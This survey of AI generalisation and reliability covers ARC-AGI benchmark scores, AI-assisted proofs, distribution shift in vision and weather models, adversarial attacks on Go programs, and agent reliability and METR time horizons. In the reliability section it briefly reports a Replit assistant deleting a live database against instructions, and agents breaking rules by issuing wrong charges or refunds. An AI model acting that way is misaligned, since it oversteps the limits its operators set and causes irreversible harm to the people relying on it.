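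ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get.

### Scores

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their attempts and found that in one common failure, the model understood what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Scores rose very quickly after that. The figures below come from ARC Prize, including the November ones in its *Results* table.

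| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

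The *Results* table does not name the harness used for the November scores. That harness almost certainly preserves reasoning, because the same table lists GPT-6's higher score.

Scores on the grid puzzles rose sharply at about the same time. ARC Prize runs an annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 24.03% in 2025. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on hidden tasks, as EconoTimes reported in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams also passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The best commercial models, which don't have these hardware limits, score up to 95.8%.

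### How the systems find the rules

Many of the successful systems use what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The system writes a program, in Python or plain English, runs it on the example pairs, uses the errors to revise it, and repeats. In the task with falling cells, a first program might move every coloured cell down one row. That reproduces the second pair but leaves the 2 in the first pair one row too high. A revised program could repeat the move until no cell can fall further, which reproduces both pairs. In late 2025, the company Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

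Test-time training applies the same idea to a network's weights. Before answering, the system trains briefly on the examples from the task at hand. This method won the contest in 2024 and 2025. An extreme version, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It trains from random weights on each puzzle for about 20 minutes, searching for the shortest description of the examples, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. That score is low by current standards, but the network has never trained on another puzzle. Gradient descent can therefore sometimes find a general rule from about three examples, if the designers build the right biases into the network.

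In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a system has to gather its own evidence. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry whose agents test a guess about the rules with a short series of actions. They then write the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files, so these remain available when the model's input fills up. The system does not train any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the one for ARC-AGI-2.

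The entry used a language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit the contest's hardware, while the 2025 winner's model had 4 billion. Better open models probably account for a good part of the rise from 24% to 91%, along with better puzzle-solving methods.

Commercial models have produced similar records without a specialised harness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra wrote rules in its own shorthand, which Marcus found vindicating.

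ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By that count it learned the games more efficiently than a typical person, but it cost much more. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 each, while the people who tested the games earned about $20 per game at most.

### The harness dispute

The gap between Astra's two scores is relevant to a dispute from July. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that ARC Prize's software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning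 and summarised old history. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because scores can otherwise reflect the skill of the people who wrote the harness. With a custom harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another game. Much of the skill in the first result evidently came from the researchers. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet sensibly rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer.

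When Astra came out, ARC Prize therefore tested it both ways. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and the other preserved its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in July and scored only 38.3%, on public games that are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. Most of that improvement must have come from the model, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

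With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the other harness, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up. More reasoning on each turn therefore seems to compensate partly for the earlier reasoning that the standard harness discards.

The gap has not closed since. With the standard harness, Faisal reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal's figures for the other harness agree with ARC Prize's own, which is some reason to trust these. The order of the models changes with the harness, so neither set of scores measures the models alone. But developers' products normally keep a model's reasoning, so the higher scores are the better guide to what these models can do in use.

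### Practice on the format

Private test tasks protect against memorised answers, but a model can still have practised the type of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI uses these colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the benchmark. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether any developer had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

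The *Results* table is consistent with the suspicion that high scores on the grid puzzles partly reflect practice. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and memory, so a model could fail at them even if it had really learned to find rules in grids.

It is harder to say whether the leading models practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, because their developers do not publish the training data. Scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months of the public games' release. Practice could teach a model how such games usually work and how to explore them, though it would still have to work out the rules of the private games. By Chollet's measure, this practice would count as relevant experience and lower the model's intelligence score, even if the model took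 the same number of actions in each game.

The contest gives some evidence that tuning a system to the public games carries over poorly to the private ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one mid-year prizewinner found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the private games. That entry's best run had all its extra components switched off.

### The Riemann hypothesis

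GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games, although according to OpenAI it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in mathematics. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. A model's record on puzzles made for the general public is evidently a poor guide to its performance on research mathematics.

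The best-known result came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function, apart from well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lies on the line where the real part of s is ½. If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers thin out very regularly. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula gives this number to within about 1.1 million.

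Computers have checked more than 12 trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found all of them on the critical line. It would take a proof to cover the infinitely many zeros beyond that range, which these checks leave untested, much as a test on the training distribution leaves other inputs untested.

The first version of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result and the proof of a broader hypothesis about related functions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By then, a 76,000-line version also existed.

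If each line of the original proof had one chance in a million of being wrong, the chance that all 17 million lines were correct would be about 1 in 24 million, so without a checker there would have been almost no reason to trust it. Lean lets a system make many wrong attempts, because none of them ends up in the finished proof. The proof shows that Claude and Alpöge could find a very long correct combination of steps, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude combines steps correctly at the first attempt. The tests on artificial languages measure that first-attempt accuracy, so a model could do poorly on them and still find a proof by trying repeatedly.

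The proof combines ideas in a new way that generations of mathematicians had failed to find. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that neural networks handle only combinations close to those in their training data. Critics may say that the proof only recombines known ideas, but in one sense every proof does, including those by people, because each step must follow from axioms and earlier results. Number theorists will have to judge whether it also contains a new idea of the kind that opens up other problems, because Lean checks only whether the steps are valid.

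Claude also had expert help with the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert's early decisions about which approach to try can save a lot of searching, and a single proof can't show how much that guidance mattered. To find out, someone would have to give the same model comparable problems with and without expert guidance.

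### Faster Fourier transforms

In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for two problems in theoretical computer science, computing the Fourier transform and multiplying two n-digit numbers. The Fourier transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of its frequencies. Programmers have used a method that takes about n log n steps since the 1960s, and the best multiplication method took about as many. The new algorithms take very slightly fewer, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Most researchers had believed that n log n was the limit for multiplication.

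OpenAI went further in November. According to Andreas Maier (December 2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, it proved that in the standard model of such computations the Fourier transform needs about

$$n\sqrt{\log n}$$

operations, and no fewer. For about a million measurements, log n is 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method may not be faster in practice at that size.

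A model that merely repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would not have looked for a faster way to multiply. Checkable answers help a system get past that opinion, because it can compare a proposed algorithm with the definition of the problem. Running an algorithm can show that it works, but the second half of the November result, that no better algorithm exists, needed a proof. OpenAI's proof passed the check in Lean.

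### The invention gap

Both results meet two conditions that Chollet and colleagues set out in January 2026. They argued that AI reasoning works reliably where the model's training covers the subject well and the answers can be verified. Mathematics has an enormous literature and proof checkers. These conditions have held up well. But they also thought that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for "paradigm-shifting innovation" still belonged to science fiction. That forecast looks too cautious, though how far off it was depends on what counts as a paradigm shift.

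Faisal reports that ARC Prize now considers leading AI systems able to work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will target what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Such tasks will be hard to mark because a new concept or question lacks what the Riemann hypothesis had, a precise statement and more than 160 years of evidence that it was worth proving. The benchmark's designers will also need to explain what they mean by invention, since a faster Fourier transform would ordinarily count as an invention.

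## Robustness to changed images, opponents and physical conditions

A network that recognises objects, plays a game or forecasts storms may do much worse when conditions change, even if its task stays the same. It has no guarantee like that of a proof checked by Lean, which stays correct wherever people use it.

### New photographs of the same things

For about a decade, the standard test in computer vision was ImageNet, in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Networks were still roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set, and the best network's accuracy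 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test. Newer networks, which had been through more of this tuning, should then have lost more. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the networks, in percentage points,

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people do about equally well on both sets. The new photographs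 were therefore harder mainly for networks.

Larger changes to the images reduced accuracy more. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an accuracy of 76.1% on clean photographs and an average of 39.2% on corrupted ones. Training on one corruption may not help with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one type of blur did not generalise to other types.

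To test changes in the scene rather than in picture quality, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people photograph objects in their own homes at random angles, against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. Networks performed 40% to 45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that they had run the networks on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the object alone. Taori and colleagues note that the reanalysis still found a substantial drop.

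### Accuracy on the line

The regularity that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data (P) and shifted data (Q). For many kinds of shift, the models fell close to a single line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P).$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the shift and hardly at all on the model. In one test, 162 models were trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and scored on images from 2016 to 2018, in the region of the world where each did worst. The line accounted for 98% of the variation. On small photographs, simple methods from before deep learning fell on the same line as modern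 networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, only moved it along the line.

This pattern is far more regular than theory requires, since bounds like Ben-David's allow two models with equal ordinary accuracy to differ widely under a shift. However, researchers can use the line to make predictions only after testing several models on labelled examples from the new conditions.

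The line also gives a way to separate robustness from general improvement. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_P(f)),$$

where β is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts. Take Recht's formula as β. A model that scores 80% on the old photographs should score 68.6% on the new ones, so if it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A model that scores 85% and 73% is more accurate on both sets, but its effective robustness is about −1.2 points.

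By this measure, most attempts to make networks robust had achieved little. Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that training against artificial corruptions often did not improve robustness to natural changes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points. One trained on 300 million of Google's pictures gained 1.1, while another trained on the same pictures lost 0.2.

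Accuracy on familiar data can also fail to predict accuracy on new data. In one test, networks had to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Among networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not make the results more predictable. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

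### Why CLIP looked robust

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP appeared to score far above the line. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and classifies a new picture by finding the class description that matches it best, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, enough to turn a 40-point drop into a 10-point drop.

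*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so the captions did not explain CLIP's robustness. The remaining explanation was CLIP's 400 million training examples. These may already have included pictures like those in the tests, which would raise CLIP's scores in the same way that leaked test material inflates language models' scores.

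Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using 200 million public pictures plus ImageNet's training photographs. For each sketch in a standard test, they removed every training picture that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did, 8.3 million pictures in total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would have scored about 14%. Close resemblance to the test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

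But the removal had left millions of other drawings in the training data. A year later, several of the same researchers removed the style altogether (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled thousands of pictures by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from sketches, paintings and other renditions. They found that at least 6.4% of the 2023 experiment's training set, or about 11 million pictures, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million pictures of different kinds and tested it on cleaned versions of the standard tests.

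| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random mixture from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them. The fraction it kept stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone would probably not have closed the gap. The 2024 paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

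Taken together, the two experiments suggest that "illusion" is too strong a word. In the 2023 experiment, CLIP could still recognise sketches after the training pictures most like them were removed. It may have combined what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketching from drawings of other things, although the 2023 paper did not settle this. In the 2024 experiment, CLIP had almost no drawings to learn the style from. The difference between the results roughly fits the theorems on compositional generalisation, which require training to include every part but not every combination. CLIP's success in 2023 showed real generalisation to new pictures, but it was much weaker evidence that CLIP could handle a new style.

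*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to artificial distortions or to images deliberately altered to fool it, so its training data did not protect it from every change.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

An opponent, unlike a photograph, can change in response to the network it faces. In the notation used earlier, it can choose the test distribution Q after training has finished. Average accuracy is then a poor guide to performance, because the opponent can repeatedly choose the rare inputs on which the system fails.

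The clearest case is the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any person and learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

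The attacking program loses even to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into unusual positions where KataGo makes serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same strategy, which also worked against other superhuman Go programs. Looking further ahead helped KataGo less than one might expect, because its search relied on a network that misjudged these positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. The original attacker won 0% of games against the retrained program, but 92% after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defence. A later attacker won 56% of games against a newer version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

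For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. New attackers beat that too, so the weakness was not limited to convolutional networks. The researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself.

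Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original one. People find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each defence separately. This fits the view that networks can miss a general rule even when their training contains many examples of it. The test was demanding, though, because the attacking program could practise at length against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A human champion might also have exploitable habits under those conditions. The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply, but by 2024 no one had shown that the defences could stop them.

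### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Even without an adversary, weather can produce events that no model has trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by withholding the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They trained one version on all the records from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every record in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a third, they removed the same number of records but kept all those containing these strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

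The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of these storms about as well as the full version did, but it was worse at predicting their strength. Its forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The version trained without other records did about as well as the full one, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

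The failure would have been hard to notice in advance because all three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the version trained without strong storms predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in that basin, it did about as well as the full model. It had evidently learned from strong storms in other basins, even though its inputs include location information that could have limited what it learned to the ocean where those storms occurred. The same held for the North Atlantic.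 Large storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

One might hope that the full model had learned the physics of strong storms. Sun and colleagues checked a basic relation between pressure and wind,

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre and g is gravity. The right side is the pull needed to keep air circling at speed V on a rotating Earth, where f depends on latitude. This relation approximately holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, it did not hold in either version's forecasts. The full model succeeded because its training included strong storms, not because it had learned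 this rule.

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early model that takes little compute to train. They expect the result to apply to newer models that learn in much the same way, but this has not yet been shown.

By ordinary measures, AI weather forecasts are very good. Sun and colleagues cite studies in which AI models outperformed the best physics-based models up to ten days ahead, including in forecasts of tropical cyclone paths. The AI models have predicted cyclones' paths much better than their strength, and have often underestimated the peak intensity of cyclones and heat waves.

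These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. Large-scale winds mostly determine a storm's path, and those winds are seldom unusual, so even the version trained without strong storms predicted paths well. Predicting strength is the harder test, and good average accuracy over many storms doesn't show how a model would handle one stronger than any it had trained on.

### Whether broader data removes failures or moves them

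Broader data removes failures in the conditions it covers. Adding drawings to CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and barely reduced its accuracy on photographs. Training on strong storms from one ocean also helped with strong storms in another. Covering a condition takes fewer examples as the rest of the training data grows. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

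The remaining failures occur in rarer conditions, so ordinary tests seldom reveal them. Suppose a network always fails in a situation that accounts for one input in 10,000. This lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a random test of 10,000 examples has about a 37% chance of not including the situation. Such a failure hardly matters in an application that sorts holiday photographs, but in a storm-warning system it could matter more than all the ordinary forecasts together. In a game, an opponent could create the situation every time they play.

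Miller and colleagues give the examples of a kitchen robot that must work in different homes and a self-driving car that must work in different cities. The cyclone experiment suggests, by analogy, that such machines should transfer well to new places that follow the same dynamics as familiar ones, and less well to others. A car trained in many dry cities might drive easily in another dry city but misjudge its braking distance on ice. A high average success rate across new cities would not rule out this error unless some of those cities were icy.

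Developers can also try to create the rare cases themselves. Hakim and Agrawal (*Gray Swan Factory*, 2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In a weather model, the altered storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes. That could bring unprecedented storms into the training distribution, but only if the weather model is right about storms nobody has observed. Sun and colleagues think storms from physics-based models are more promising for this than storms from generative AI, which has not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

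## Reliability and transfer in real work

Rare failures matter as much in office work as in storm forecasting. An AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) that gets 90% of its tasks right may be a good assistant if a person reviews everything it does. The same success rate could be unacceptable if the agent issues refunds overnight without supervision, especially if nobody can tell which refunds will be wrong.

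### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton team, treats these concerns separately from average ability. It divides reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. One of its motivating cases was an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

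Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. If p_t is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task t, and there are T tasks, then its outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

Two agents can both average 60% on ten tasks but differ in consistency. One always solves the same six and never solves the other four, so its consistency score is 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its score is 0.04. Given five attempts at a task, the inconsistent agent succeeds at least once 99% of the time but succeeds all five times only 8% of the time. It would do well in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt. Most employers would prefer the consistent agent, because they could learn which four tasks not to give it.

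Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions relative to its ordinary accuracy. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, then compared its stated confidence with the results. An agent that always reports 60% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

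Safety here means limited harm. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the agent's rate of rule violations and their average severity. Rabanser and colleagues left this score out of their overall reliability score because an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would still get 0.99.

Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over this period, but reliability improved only moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better, but on the general tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. The newest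 models broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The slow progress is harder to interpret because the consistency measure gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails every task every time. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. An agent with close to 100% accuracy must also score close to 1, so very capable models would eventually become consistent anyway. The study used only one harness for each set of tasks, and it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

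### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how AI agents' abilities are growing, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working.

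METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The constants α and β differ between models. The curve crosses 50% when log₂ t equals α/β, which gives the 50% horizon, and METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.

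*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires tasks less than a fifth as long. These figures imply that β is about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. If the curve held at 99% success, the horizon would be only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

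By November 2026, the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80%. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%, but this is only a rough guess.

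### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old tasks were becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

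Human times are uncertain too, because METR had to use expert estimates or similar substitutes for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, most of the 14 new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

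Another problem is that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 older tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long people took. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that the relationship may not stay the same for tasks longer than those measured so far.

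METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and the people METR uses to time them start with no knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new freelancer two hours, and an experienced employee might finish it much sooner. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

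### Whether failures are random

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that success declines on longer tasks because an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one reason to expect this, which is that a task may be a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Ord's proposal is LeCun's error formula with human minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour ones.

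Newer analysis does not support a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts that the chance of failing per minute probably falls. The change of mind followed a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a more flexible formula that one can write as

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}},$$

where h is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, this is Ord's original model, and if κ is below 1, the failure rate declines. *The Half-Life Tax*, a web page that models the costs of AI agents, gives Hamilton's values as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower.

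GPT-5's figures show how much this matters. Every row below assumes its 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Model of failure | 80% horizon | Success on tasks of about nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (κ = 1) | 44 minutes | 6% |
| Declining rate (κ = 0.67) | 25 minutes | 17% |
| METR's curve | 25 minutes | 24% |

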